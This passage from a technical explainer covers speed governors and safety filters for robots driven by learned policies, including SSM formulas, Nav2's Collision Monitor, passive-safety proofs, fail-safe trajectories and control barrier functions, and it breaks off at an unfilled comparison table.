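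An arm that carries a heavy part or stretches far from its base may well brake at half the rate it reached when tested without a load. If the governor still uses 2.5 m/s², it lets the arm move 70% too fast.

Some robots don't have a single stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on the policy that keeps it balanced and on where it is in its stride. Engineers have to use the longest stop they have measured, which bounds the distance only for the cases they tested. An arm bolted to a table can lock its joints, so its stopping time is much easier to characterise.

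The value for $v_h$ usually comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices. It sets 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. In the sorting task the person stands at the table and reaches, so the higher value applies, and the robot arm must stop at 0.55 metres instead of 0.49. The 2024 edition also covers separation distances that change while the machine runs, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*.

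Measuring the person's actual speed allows a much higher limit. At a distance of one metre, the arm could move at 1.16 m/s if the person's hand is moving at 0.5 m/s, and at 1.60 m/s if the hand is at rest. But the formula is valid only if the person keeps the measured speed until the arm has stopped. Stopping from 1.60 m/s takes 0.79 seconds. If the person steps forward at 1.6 m/s just after the measurement, the person and the arm together cover about two metres in that time, twice the distance between them. Pupa and colleagues justify using the measured value by assuming that people change speed more slowly than robots do. That may hold for someone walking past, but it's a poor assumption for a hand that darts out to catch a falling block. A governor that uses measured speeds needs to allow for how quickly a person can speed up.

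The approaching object may be a machine rather than a person. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* lists other robots and automated guided vehicles among the things that enter a robot's workspace. A vehicle with a top speed of 0.5 m/s could have a lower $v_h$ than a person if the sensors can reliably tell the two apart.

### Steps, ramps and the square-root curve

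Many workplaces don't vary the robot's speed with distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the usual practice as running the robot at one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace. This wastes time whenever nobody is near.

*Stepped zones* are the next simplest rule. Pupa and colleagues describe a typical layout with a green area where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow one where it slows and a red one where it stops. Each boundary must leave the robot enough room to stop from the speed it has when it gets there. If the arm runs at 1 m/s in the green area and 0.5 m/s in the yellow one, the yellow area must begin at 1.48 metres and the red one at 0.94 metres. The arm then stands still at 0.9 metres, where the formula would allow 0.46 m/s. Someone who hovers around a boundary also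 makes the arm speed up and brake repeatedly, so engineers usually set the distance for returning to the higher speed a little further out.

A *linear ramp* replaces the steps with a straight line, $v = k(d - d_0)$, where $d_0$ is the distance at which the robot stops and $k$ is the slope. As the arm follows the ramp toward a wall, the distance shrinks at rate $v$, so the limit falls at rate $kv$:

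$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k\,\frac{dd}{dt} = -kv.$$

To follow the ramp, an arm moving at speed $v$ must be able to decelerate at $kv$, where $k$ is the ramp's slope. It needs the most braking at the outer edge, where it is fastest. A ramp from 1 m/s to zero over 0.25 metres has a slope of 4 per second, so it requires 4 m/s² at the outer edge, but the arm can brake at only 2.5 m/s². The arm also travels 15 centimetres during its reaction time and needs another 20 to stop, for a total of 35. It passes the end of the ramp at 0.71 m/s and stops 10 centimetres inside the margin.

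A ramp from speed $v$ therefore has to be at least $v^2/a$ long, which is twice the braking distance. For 1 m/s this is 40 centimetres, and that also happens to be just enough to absorb a delay of 0.15 seconds. If a person approaches, the distance shrinks at $v + v_h$ and the required deceleration rises to $k(v + v_h)$. With the person at 1.6 m/s, the ramp has to be 1.04 metres long, from 0.49 to 1.53 metres. (The slope $k$ also has a close relative in control barrier functions.)

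The third rule is the *square-root curve*, which is the SSM formula itself. The table compares all three rules for an arm with a top speed of 1 m/s and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s.

| Measured distance | Stepped zones | Linear ramp | Square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0 | 0.11 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 0.90 m | 0 | 0.39 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.73 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
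| 1.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.97 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

Near a person, the ramp is never more than 0.08 m/s below the curve. The person's speed dominates the formula and makes the curve almost straight, so a well-chosen ramp can follow it closely. Near a wall, the curve bends more and the ramp is up to 0.2 m/s below it. The steps give up the most speed, particularly just outside the red area's ideal boundary, where the person in the sorting task spends much of the time.

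The curve has one further advantage. An arm that follows it decelerates at

$$a\,\frac{v + v_h}{v + v_h + aT},$$

which is always less than $a$, so the brakes can keep up at any distance. But this gentleness causes a problem when the commands take effect late. The derivation assumed that the arm brakes at the full rate after the reaction time, while a governor that only scales each command to the latest limit brakes less hard than that. If the arm approaches a wall at 1 m/s with a delay of 0.15 seconds, such a governor lets it run about 3 centimetres into the margin. One remedy is to order full braking whenever the measured speed exceeds the limit. A smoother one is to work out how far the commands already on their way will carry the arm, subtract that from the clearance and apply $\sqrt{2ac}$, the limit without delay, to what is left.

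Sensor noise also changes the speed limit, and the effect is larger where the curve is steeper. Close to a wall, the slope approaches $1/T$, or 6.7 per second, so a reading that flickers by one centimetre makes the limit flicker by 6.7 cm/s. With the person's speed in the formula, the same flicker changes the limit by at most 1.3 cm/s.

### A ramp in working robot cells

Bajrami and colleagues studied two robot cells in production at industrial partners. In each, a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a warning field around it. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field and runs at its nominal speed when the warning field is clear. In between, its speed follows a linear ramp. The team found this ramp sufficient without a more elaborate rule, and a safety assessor can understand it during acceptance tests.

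The ramp in these cells lies outside the distance the robot needs to stop. The protective field's radius, calculated with the same formula as above, covers the robot's reaction and braking distance and a person walking at 1.6 m/s. So if the ramp failed and the robot reached the field's edge at its full permitted speed, the protective stop would still leave enough room. The drawback is that the robot stands still throughout the field. With the example values and a top speed of 1 m/s, the field would extend to 1.48 metres, whereas the square-root curve would still allow 0.80 m/s at 1.25 metres.

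The study is mainly about how large to make the field. A larger field lets the robot move faster, but people passing by enter it more often, and each entry makes the robot stop and restart. The best size depends on how much foot traffic the cell gets, which nobody knows when installing the cell.

The researchers mounted a depth camera in each cell and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software separated people working at the cell from passers-by. The team then replayed the recorded paths against each candidate field, counted the stops it would have caused, and chose the field that wasted the least working time. They calculated this waste as the sum of two losses. One is the rate of stops multiplied by the time a stop and restart take. The other is proportional to the share of its nominal speed that the robot has to give up.

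In one cell, the safety distance shrank from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Under the SSM formula with the example values, this would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s, so productivity would rise only if the robot gained more from fewer interruptions than it lost in speed. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. This is modest evidence for a general claim, because only two cells took part and non-disclosure agreements kept the full data unpublished. Still, it is plausible that the highest speed limit may not produce the most work for a robot in a busy place.

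The camera only produced a recommendation and had no control over the robot. A safety engineer reviewed the recommendation before anyone changed the field. An error in the learned person detector could therefore make the advice worse but couldn't make the cell less safe, and the companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. Even so, the researchers found no further customers. Companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

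### Total speed or speed toward the obstacle

So far we have assumed that the arm moves straight at the obstacle. In practice it moves in all directions, and the governor can cap either its total speed or only the part of its velocity directed toward the obstacle.

A cap on total speed can trap the robot. Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres from the wall of the sorting box, inside the 25-centimetre margin. The limit is zero, so the governor blocks every command, including the one that would move the gripper away. Because the wall won't move either, the arm stays frozen until somebody intervenes. A person resting a hand on the table 40 centimetres from the gripper also freezes the arm, although backing away would be better for both the person and the robot.

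A *directional limit* avoids this. Pupa and colleagues argue that a robot moving away from a person needs no limit, and apply theirs only to the speed toward the person. For each link $i$ of the arm, they take the direction $n_i$ from the link to the person and look for the largest scaling factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 with

$$\alpha\, n_i^{\top} J_i(q)\,\dot q \le V_{\max,i} \quad \text{for every link } i.$$

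Here $\dot q$ contains the commanded joint speeds, and the matrix $J_i$ converts them into the motion of link $i$. The same factor scales every joint speed, so the arm stays on its path. If every link is moving away from the person, the left side is negative and the command passes at full speed. A link that moves at 60 degrees to the line between it and the person closes the gap at half its speed. At one metre, it could therefore move at 1.13 m/s, compared with 0.56 m/s under a cap on total speed.

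Pupa's team also limits joint acceleration, which weakens their claim that the problem always has a solution. The claim relies on a complete stop, $\alpha = 0$, always being permitted, but a fast arm can't stop within one control cycle. If the speed limit drops suddenly, no value of $\alpha$ meets all the conditions. The claim holds as long as the speed limit falls no faster than the arm can brake, but a hand appearing from behind the box makes it fall faster than that.

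A directional limit accounts only for the arm's current direction, so it doesn't protect against the path bending toward a person while the arm is stopping. For example, a gripper sweeping sideways at 1 m/s, 60 centimetres from a hand, has zero speed toward the hand, so the directional limit allows the motion. If the arm has to stop, it continues along its path for another 35 centimetres and may curve toward the hand. A total cap would allow only 0.13 m/s at that distance. It covers every change of direction because the arm can't travel further than its stopping distance, however the path bends.

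If the governor has the arm's path, it can check the limit at each point the arm would pass through while stopping. The sorting policy predicts 16 steps, about half a second of motion, which covers the 35 centimetres when the prediction is new. By the time the next prediction is due, only a third of a second of predicted motion is left, which is slightly too short. The governor would then have to slow the arm or trigger a new prediction sooner.

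Retreat also needs checks, because an arm that backs away from one person may swing its elbow into another. A governor adds no motion, so the arm moves away from the box wall only if the policy commands a retreat. For a robot with an unpredictable policy, a reasonable compromise is a total cap that still allows a low fixed speed for motions that increase the distance to everything nearby.

### The modes of Nav2's Collision Monitor

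Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, includes a speed governor called the Collision Monitor. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, the monitor places zones around the robot and acts when a zone contains at least a set number of sensor points (four by default). If several zones trigger at once, the strictest applies. Each zone uses one of four modes.

| Mode | Effect | Default setting |
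|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the robot until the zone is clear | – |
| Slowdown | Multiplies the speed by a fixed ratio | 0.5 |
| Limit | Caps the forward and turning speeds | 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s |
| Approach | Slows the robot so that it always stays a set time away from a collision | 2 seconds |

Stop, slowdown and limit are all stepped zones, but slowdown and limit treat a learned policy's commands differently. Slowdown multiplies the commanded speed by a fixed ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, a command of 0.6 m/s becomes 0.3 m/s, and an erratic command of 3 m/s becomes 1.5 m/s. Only limit caps the speed whatever the command, so it is the right choice if the policy's own output is unbounded.

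The approach mode amounts to a linear ramp with a slope of $1/\tau$, because a robot at distance $d$ can go no faster than $d/\tau$ if it is to stay $\tau$ seconds from a collision. The default of two seconds gives a slope of 0.5 per second, which is gentle enough for almost any brakes. However, the monitor predicts the collision from the robot's own speed and doesn't account for a person walking toward the robot. At half a metre it would permit 0.25 m/s, while the SSM formula permits almost nothing.

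Zone sizes, like any other step, have to account for delay and braking. Nav2's tutorial *Using Collision Monitor* sets up a simulated robot with a slowdown zone that reaches 0.6 metres ahead and a stop zone that reaches 0.4 metres. A robot arriving at 1 m/s would have only 20 centimetres to slow down before the stop zone and, with the example values for delay and braking, would enter it at 0.87 m/s. Nav2 measures both distances from the origin of the robot's base, not from its front bumper, so part of each zone lies over the robot.

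Nav2 can also switch between zones according to the commanded velocity. In its example, the zone for driving forward reaches 35 centimetres ahead of the robot, and the zone for reversing reaches only 20 ahead. A robot with an obstacle 30 centimetres in front of it can't go forward but may back away, so the zones act as a coarse directional limit. However, an unpredictable policy could issue a command outside all the configured speed ranges, in which case the monitor logs a warning and keeps the previous zone. The ranges in the example end at 1 m/s, so a command of 1.2 m/s just after a standstill could leave the robot with its smallest zone.

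By default, the monitor stops the robot if a sensor has sent nothing for two seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time. The example configuration sets the laser scanner's timeout to 0.2 seconds, which reduces the distance to 32 centimetres. The robot's margin has to include those 32 centimetres.

Nav2 requires the monitor to be the last program that changes the velocity command, since any program after it could raise the speed again. The monitor runs on an ordinary processor and accepts any kind of sensor. According to its documentation, it offers no hard real-time safety certification.

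## What a speed limit can guarantee when the policy is unpredictable

The formulas for the speed limit have no term for the policy, so the limit is the same whether the policy commands a sensible motion or an absurd one. A fixed limit can therefore guarantee something about commands that nobody predicted. How much it guarantees depends on which collisions the robot has to prevent.

### Kinds of guarantee

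No robot can guarantee that a moving person will never run into it. A person can walk into a robot that is standing still, and a robot that tries to dodge may be slower than the person or have no room to move. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore ask who is to blame for a collision. They distinguish four guarantees for wheeled robots.

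| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What it must know about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches a stationary obstacle | That they don't move |
| Passive safety | It is at rest whenever a collision happens | Their top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | Their top speed, reaction time and braking ability |
| Passive orientation safety | It is at rest in any collision with something its sensors cover | Their top speed |

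The SSM speed limit aims at passive safety. Near a wall, the same limit gives static safety, because a wall never runs into anything.

Passive safety permits some reckless behaviour. A delivery robot may pull out in front of a forklift and stop dead, and the crash then counts as the forklift's fault. Passive friendly safety prevents this by also requiring the robot to leave the other party enough room to stop. A person who walks at 1.6 m/s, takes one second to notice the robot and then slows at 2 m/s² needs 2.24 metres to stop, so the robot has to come to rest at least that far away. This is reasonable in a warehouse aisle, but it isn't possible for the sorting arm when someone's hands are 40 centimetres from the gripper.

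Passive orientation safety is less strict than plain passive safety, which would require a robot to stop when somebody is close behind it, even if driving on would widen the gap. Under passive orientation safety, Mitsch and colleagues make the robot responsible only for the directions it can observe, provided it stays inside the area it has observed.

Power and force limiting (PFL) guarantees a bound on contact energy instead. If a mass $m$ acts on the person at the point of contact and the energy limit is $E$, the speed limit is

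$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}}.$$

A 4-kilogram mass can move at up to 0.36 m/s under the 0.265-joule limit that Römer's team used for a free hand, but only 0.08 m/s under their 0.014-joule limit for a hand that the arm could trap. The mass to use in this calculation is difficult to determine. Thumm and colleagues report that the industrial standard approximates it as half the robot's total mass, and that later experiments showed this to be wrong. They recommend the *reflected mass*, the inertia that the arm presents at the point of contact in the direction of the impact.

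### Safe for every sequence of commands

The argument for passive safety is an induction, and it is short enough to give in full. Call a state "stoppable" if the robot could brake from it right now and come to rest before anything reached it. With deceleration $a$, clearance $c$ and an obstacle that moves at up to $v_h$, a robot moving at speed $v$ is in a stoppable state if

$$c > \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_h\,\frac{v}{a}.$$

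A robot at rest is always in a stoppable state, and that is where the robot starts.

When a control cycle begins in a stoppable state, the layer checks the policy's command before letting it through. It calculates the worst position and speed that could result by the time it can next intervene, assuming the obstacle approaches as fast as it can. If that outcome is still stoppable, the layer lets the command through. Otherwise, it brakes. Braking from a stoppable state leads to another stoppable state, because the robot has completed part of a stop that it had room for. Either way, the next cycle also begins in a stoppable state, and so does every cycle after it.

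This guarantee does not depend on the policy's accuracy. The robot will be at rest in any collision even if the policy is out of distribution, badly trained, under an attacker's control or outputting random numbers. The guarantee does not cover task performance, and a random policy will sort few blocks.

Even a robot that never moves is passively safe, so Mitsch and colleagues prove separately that, under suitable conditions, their safe robots can still reach waypoints and get through intersections. Such a proof requires a controller that tries to reach the goal. A learned policy might keep commanding the arm toward a hand that isn't going to move, and the arm would then wait indefinitely.

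### The machine-checked proof

Mitsch and colleagues carried out this argument in KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. They started from the dynamic window algorithm, an established method for steering wheeled robots. The algorithm first discards every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot could not stop in time, then picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. The proof shows that *all* the remaining combinations are safe, so it does not depend on how the algorithm picks among them.

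Their model of the controller therefore doesn't specify which of the allowed actions the robot takes. In every cycle, the robot may brake, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerate as hard as it can along any curve that passes a safety test. The proof has to hold for every possible series of these choices, so a learned policy can make them without affecting the proof. Mitsch and colleagues note that their results also apply to other planners if a runtime check compares each decision with the safety test.

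In the notation used so far, with $A$ for the robot's maximum acceleration and $T$ for the longest time between two control decisions, including all delays, the test is

$$c > \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_h\,\frac{v}{a} + \left(\frac{A}{a} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}T^2 + T(v + v_h)\right).$$

The first two terms cover braking, as before. The last covers what happens before the robot can react. The robot may speed up during that time, which brings it closer and leaves it with more speed to lose afterwards.

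If $A$ is zero, this reduces to the SSM condition. For a robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with the usual example values and an acceleration of up to 1 m/s², the full condition requires a clearance of 83 centimetres and the SSM condition requires 69. A speed governor prevents the robot from exceeding the speed cap between two checks, so the SSM condition is enough if $v$ is the capped speed. A layer that checks the current speed and then passes on an acceleration command needs the full condition.

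The theorem states that a robot that starts at rest and follows this rule is passively safe forever, for all parameter values. Obstacles may turn in any direction at any moment, as long as they move continuously and no faster than $v_h$. The robot's path may also curve, which the proof handles by showing that the robot stays within a square centered on its earlier position, with a half-width equal to the distance it has driven since. The square keeps the arithmetic manageable, but the robot has to stay up to 41% farther than necessary from obstacles that lie diagonally to the axes.

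A proof like this applies to a model of the robot, as Mitsch and colleagues state. Their model describes a wheeled robot that drives forward on a flat floor, and they extended it to cover sensor error and imperfect motors. The same reasoning applies to an arm if it holds for the arm's fastest-moving point, but that version would need its own proof.

### Fail-safe trajectories

SARA shield, Thumm and colleagues' safety filter for robot arms, uses the same induction but checks a whole motion instead of a distance. In each control cycle, it takes the next small step of the policy's intended motion and appends a *fail-safe trajectory*, a stopping motion that follows the policy's path and that the robot can always fall back on.

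The filter then calculates two sets for each moment until the arm would be at rest. One contains all the space the arm's links could occupy. The other contains all the space the person's body parts could reach if each can move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. Both sets are deliberately too large, and the filter builds them from capsules so that it can test for overlap quickly. If the two sets never overlap, the arm takes the step, and the filter keeps the new stop in reserve. If they overlap at any moment, the arm carries out the stop the filter verified in the previous cycle.

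A filter that checks the arm's planned path lets the arm keep moving in many cases where a distance rule would slow it. A gripper moving past a person needs only the space along its path to be clear, whereas a cap on total speed must be low enough to be safe even if the gripper heads straight for the person. However, the filter needs the path in advance, a model of every link, and a current measurement of the person's posture.

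Thumm and colleagues mainly use the method to permit contact. If the two sets overlap, the arm may keep moving, provided its energy at that moment is low enough to be harmless. They cite experiments in which a free body part could safely take up to 20 times the contact force that a clamped one could. A filter that can't tell the two cases apart has to treat every contact as clamping. SARA shield uses the sets it has already calculated to rule out clamping where it can, which lets the arm move faster most of the time.

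### What the proof takes for granted

The proof by induction assumes bounds on sensing error and obstacle speed, known braking strength, a safety layer that always responds in time, and a tracking controller that carries out the commands it receives. It also assumes that every obstacle appears in the sensor data while the robot can still stop for it.

The table shows what happens if one of these fails. In the example, the arm is moving at the permitted 0.56 m/s, one metre from a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, when the layer orders a stop. If nothing fails, the two get 75 centimetres closer and the arm stops 25 centimetres from the person. Each row changes one thing and assumes that the whole 25-centimetre margin can absorb it.

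| What goes wrong | Speed of the arm at contact |
|---|---|
| The arm brakes at 1.25 m/s² instead of 2.5 | 0.13 m/s |
| The true distance is 0.60 m, not the measured 1 m | 0.22 m/s |
| The person lunges at 3 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Braking starts after 0.35 s instead of 0.15 s | 0.26 m/s |
| A hand appears 30 cm away without warning | 0.56 m/s |
| The tracking controller ignores the order | 0.56 m/s |

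Most of these contacts are slow because the limit had already reduced the arm's speed before anything went wrong. The limit lets the arm move faster near a wall, so impacts there are worse. If an arm with half its expected braking power is moving at the permitted 1.60 m/s when it receives the order to brake one metre from a wall, it hits the wall at 0.81 m/s.

The sensing assumption is the hardest to meet without a motion-tracking system. A learned person detector has an error rate but no guaranteed bound on its error, and the proof doesn't cover anyone the detector misses. The proof also fails when a hand comes out from behind the box, even if the sensors work perfectly. Between two readings, the robot goes from being able to stop in time to being unable to, and the layer can only brake to limit the damage.

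The maximum human speed assumed in the proof is a convention, and a person who trips or lunges can exceed it. The guarantee then fails even though the robot behaved as required. Assuming a higher speed would cover more of these cases but would also slow the robot around people who move normally.

A delay is dangerous with a simple governor because if its program hangs, the motors may keep running at the last commanded speed. Mitsch and colleagues note that no robot is safe without an upper limit on this delay, since its controller might never run. SARA shield handles delays better because it has already stored a verified stop. If the next check doesn't finish in time, the arm can carry out that stop, as long as something other than the frozen program triggers it.

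The policy can affect some of these assumptions too. It can make the robot pick up a heavy object, which reduces how quickly the robot can brake, hold a long object that the robot's model doesn't include, or block the camera with its elbow. The parameters therefore have to hold for everything the policy could make the robot do. For instance, the assumed deceleration should be what the robot can achieve with the heaviest object the gripper can lift, unless the layer can measure the load.

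### Learned controllers below the layer

The proof holds even if the policy above the layer is unpredictable, but a learned controller below the layer can invalidate it. The sorting arm has an ordinary tracking controller whose error engineers can bound. Many legged robots instead use a neural network to turn velocity commands into steps. If the layer commands zero velocity, the network controls how the robot stops, and the robot may need another step or two to keep its balance.

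*DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. A navigation policy produces velocity commands, and a separate, fixed walking network carries them out. A safety filter for such a robot usually uses a simplified model in which the velocity changes exactly as commanded. The real robot deviates from that model, so a command can satisfy the filter's condition while the robot's actual motion violates it.

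They responded by moving the filter into training. The filter calculated a safe alternative to each command, and the training rewarded the navigation policy according to how well it met the filter's conditions. But the robot always carried out the policy's own command, so the policy also learned from its mistakes. The finished policy steered the real humanoid around moving people with no filter running, but the induction argument no longer applies because nothing checks the commands. The robot's safety instead depends on how well the training covered the situations it meets.

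*Disturbance models* keep the filter and treat the difference between the commanded and the actual motion as an outside push on the robot. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) tests such a filter on a simulated car that drives at constant speed while its steering strays randomly from the command. The error takes about half a second to fade, which makes it harder to handle than an error that changes sign at every step and averages out. A walking robot that leans into a turn probably makes errors like this. The filter lets the car pass close to an obstacle if only a large, sustained error would cause a collision. As the noise grew, the car reached its goal faster with this filter than with the competing ones. However, a filter counted as acceptable in this comparison if 95% of its runs were safe. That standard is useful for comparing filters but would be a poor one for a robot that meets people hundreds of times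 a day.

A speed governor needs a simpler measure, the longest distance the robot travels after a stop command. Suppose a humanoid walking at 0.8 m/s has to finish a step that takes 0.4 seconds, and then slows at 1 m/s². It needs 0.64 metres to stop, compared with 0.25 metres for the example arm at the same speed. If a person is approaching at 1.6 m/s, the required clearance is 2.56 metres for the humanoid and 1.00 metre for the arm.

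Tests of the humanoid's stopping distance can only show how often it is likely to exceed a given distance. If 300 test stops all stay within that distance, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of stops under the same conditions exceed it. This result doesn't cover stops on a wet floor or while carrying a heavy box. Testing stops is still much better than testing the whole navigation policy, because stopping is a single behaviour that an engineer can repeat from many speeds and phases of the stride. A designer could also train a separate network only to stop the robot quickly, and switch to it in an emergency, but its stopping distance would need the same tests.

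### Robots that cannot stop

Some vehicles can't rely on braking to stay safe. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and a hydrofoil boat sinks back onto its hull if it slows too much. Engineers often model such vehicles as a *Dubins car*, which moves at a constant speed and steers with a limited turning rate. A speed governor is useless here, but the induction still works if turning away replaces stopping.

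*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* studies a ground robot of this kind that drives at 1 m/s and turns at no more than 0.5 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 2 metres. If the robot heads straight at a flat wall, it gets 2 metres closer while turning to run alongside, so it must start turning when it is more than 2 metres away. In one illustrated case, a filter that used only the distance to the obstacle reacted so late that even the hardest left or right turn ended in a collision.

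The dissertation's own filter uses a neural network to estimate how much room the robot needs in addition to the plain distance. In ten real obstacle courses, the robot succeeded twice with a planner that used only distance, and all ten times when the filter corrected the same planner's commands. Ten trials is a small sample. The filter's safety value also dipped slightly below zero at times, meaning the robot had left the set of states the filter classifies as safe, but the extra margin around the obstacles prevented a collision.

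A robot that can't stop also needs longer-range sensors. This robot's sensors covered 3 metres in each direction, and it travelled 5 centimetres between observations, which left about a metre to spare in front of a flat wall. It needs more room to turn in the inner corner between two shelves, and the spare metre may not be enough there.

Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, derive the room for a turn exactly. They treat the obstacle as a straight wall that may itself be moving. If the wall is stationary, the boat's tightest turning radius is $r$, and the boat has to turn through an angle $\beta$ to run parallel to the wall, then it needs

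$$b = r\,(1 - \cos\beta).$$

When the boat heads straight at the wall, $\beta$ is 90 degrees and the boat needs one turning radius of distance. If the wall is approaching, the boat has to turn further, until it is moving away as fast as the wall is advancing, and the gap shrinks until then. In their simulations, the boat moved at 0.8 m/s and had a turning radius of 1.6 metres. Their formula gives these distances for a boat heading straight at the wall.

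| Speed of the approaching wall | Room the boat needs to turn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 3.06 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 5.03 m |

Trende and Ögren prove that a boat can avoid the wall forever if and only if it has this much room in at least one turning direction. The theorem only covers walls moving at up to 0.8 m/s, because a boat can't escape a wall that moves faster than it does. In 500 random simulations with a round obstacle, their filter avoided every collision as long as the obstacle was slower than the boat. They then tested it on a real hydrofoil boat.

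The example arm doesn't have this restriction. The person approaching at 1.6 m/s is faster than the arm, but the arm can still be passively safe because passive safety requires nothing more of it once it is at rest. A vehicle that never rests can't be safe in this way, so it needs a guarantee that it will get away. It may also have to avoid places that other robots can enter. Trende and Ögren's filter keeps the boat out of any channel too narrow for a U-turn.

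For other machines, stopping is possible but not safe. A humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over and can hit anyone closer than its height. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a delivery robot that halts on a level crossing may be hit by a train. The induction requires a state that the robot can always reach and then safely maintain. For an arm on a table this is standstill, but for a humanoid it might be standing on both feet, and the reaction time then has to include the steps it takes to get there.

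### Harm at permitted speeds

The guarantee covers collisions with the robot's body, and a robot can hurt someone in other ways while it obeys the limit.

Braking can itself cause harm. If the arm carries a cup of hot coffee and brakes at 2.5 m/s², the coffee's surface tilts by about 14 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the coffee rises by a centimetre at the front edge, and sloshing can push it higher. Gentler braking prevents the spill but lengthens the stop, so the arm has to move more slowly near people. Braking at 1 m/s² lowers the speed limit one metre from an approaching person from 0.56 to 0.27 m/s. The governor would also need a signal indicating that the cup is full.

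A governor that limits only the arm's speed doesn't control when the gripper opens, so the sorting policy may release a block at any time. A block that falls one metre lands at 4.4 m/s, much faster than the governor would let the arm move near a foot. If the arm is moving horizontally at 1 m/s when the gripper opens, the block lands 45 centimetres past the release point, although the arm could have stopped within 35 centimetres.

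Crushing depends on force more than speed. An arm moving at two centimetres per second can crush a hand against the table, and its motors may keep pressing after it has stopped. Thumm and colleagues therefore guarantee only that SARA shield limits the first peak of force in a contact, which they take to last half a second. A separate method must make the arm yield if it keeps pressing after that. The gripper's fingers need their own force limit for the same reason.

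Sharp objects make even a permitted contact dangerous. Thumm and colleagues cite tests in which edged tools damaged the skin of tissue samples at contact levels that the industrial standard allows for a trapped body part. If a learned policy can pick up a knife, an energy limit for blunt contact no longer protects people, so the safety layer has to detect the knife or keep the arm out of reach.

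## Control barrier functions and how they relate to a speed limit

A control barrier function (CBF) keeps a robot's state inside a safe set, and a speed governor is closely related. If a robot carries out velocity commands immediately and the obstacles don't move, a governor with a linear ramp automatically meets the CBF condition. The two layers differ mainly in how they treat motion that doesn't lead toward the obstacle, and in what they do when no command meets every condition.

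### From a safe set to a filter

A designer chooses a function $h$ of the robot's state and defines the safe set as all states with $h \ge 0$. The simplest choice of $h$ is the clearance.

A filter can't just check the sign of $h$, because $h$ is still positive a moment before the robot crosses the boundary. The CBF condition therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses, in units of "per second". With $\gamma = 2$, a clearance of 20 centimetres may shrink at up to 0.4 m/s and a clearance of 1 centimetre at up to 0.02 m/s. A clearance of zero may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, then

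$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

which never reaches zero. A robot that starts with 20 centimetres of clearance has at least 2.7 centimetres left after one second and 0.4 after two.

The function $h$ is a CBF only if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one available command that meets the condition. Many applications skip this check.

Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, build the filter for a robot whose command is its velocity $v$. If $n$ is the direction pointing straight away from the obstacle, the clearance changes at the rate $n^\top v$. The filter, known as a CBF-QP, then looks for the permitted velocity closest to the nominal command $v_{\text{nom}}$:

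$$\min_v \; \|v - v_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad n^\top v \ge -\gamma h.$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear conditions to meet. With one obstacle it has an explicit solution:

$$v^* = v_{\text{nom}} + \max\left(0,\; -\gamma h - n^\top v_{\text{nom}}\right) n.$$

If the nominal command would move the robot toward the obstacle at a speed of $\gamma h$ or less, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter removes only the excess approach speed. Each additional obstacle adds a condition, and the filter then usually needs a numerical solver, which is rarely too slow. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) reports that walking robots and scale cars have run similar programs 200 to 1,000 times a second.

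As in the induction argument for passive safety, the nominal command can be anything. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes an early use of this property in a laboratory of small robots that outside users control remotely. A CBF filter at the velocity level restricts the commands they send, so the laboratory doesn't have to inspect their programs first. In one experiment, ten robots swapped positions with the filter running.

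### One ramp and three different commands

Near a fixed obstacle, the CBF condition limits the approach speed to $\gamma h$, which is the linear ramp of a speed governor with slope $\gamma$.

A governor that caps the robot's *total* speed at $\gamma h$ always satisfies the condition, because the approach speed can't exceed the total speed. It also satisfies the conditions for all other obstacles, since it bases the cap on the smallest clearance. It needs no gradient or solver. The theorem behind CBFs guarantees safety for any sufficiently smooth control rule that meets the condition, so it covers this governor as well as the CBF-QP.

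Suppose a robot has 0.2 metres of clearance from a wall and $\gamma$ is 2 per second, so the approach speed may be at most 0.4 m/s. The policy commands 0.8 m/s toward the wall and 0.6 m/s along it, for a combined speed of 1 m/s.

| Layer | Speed toward the wall | Speed along the wall | Total speed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
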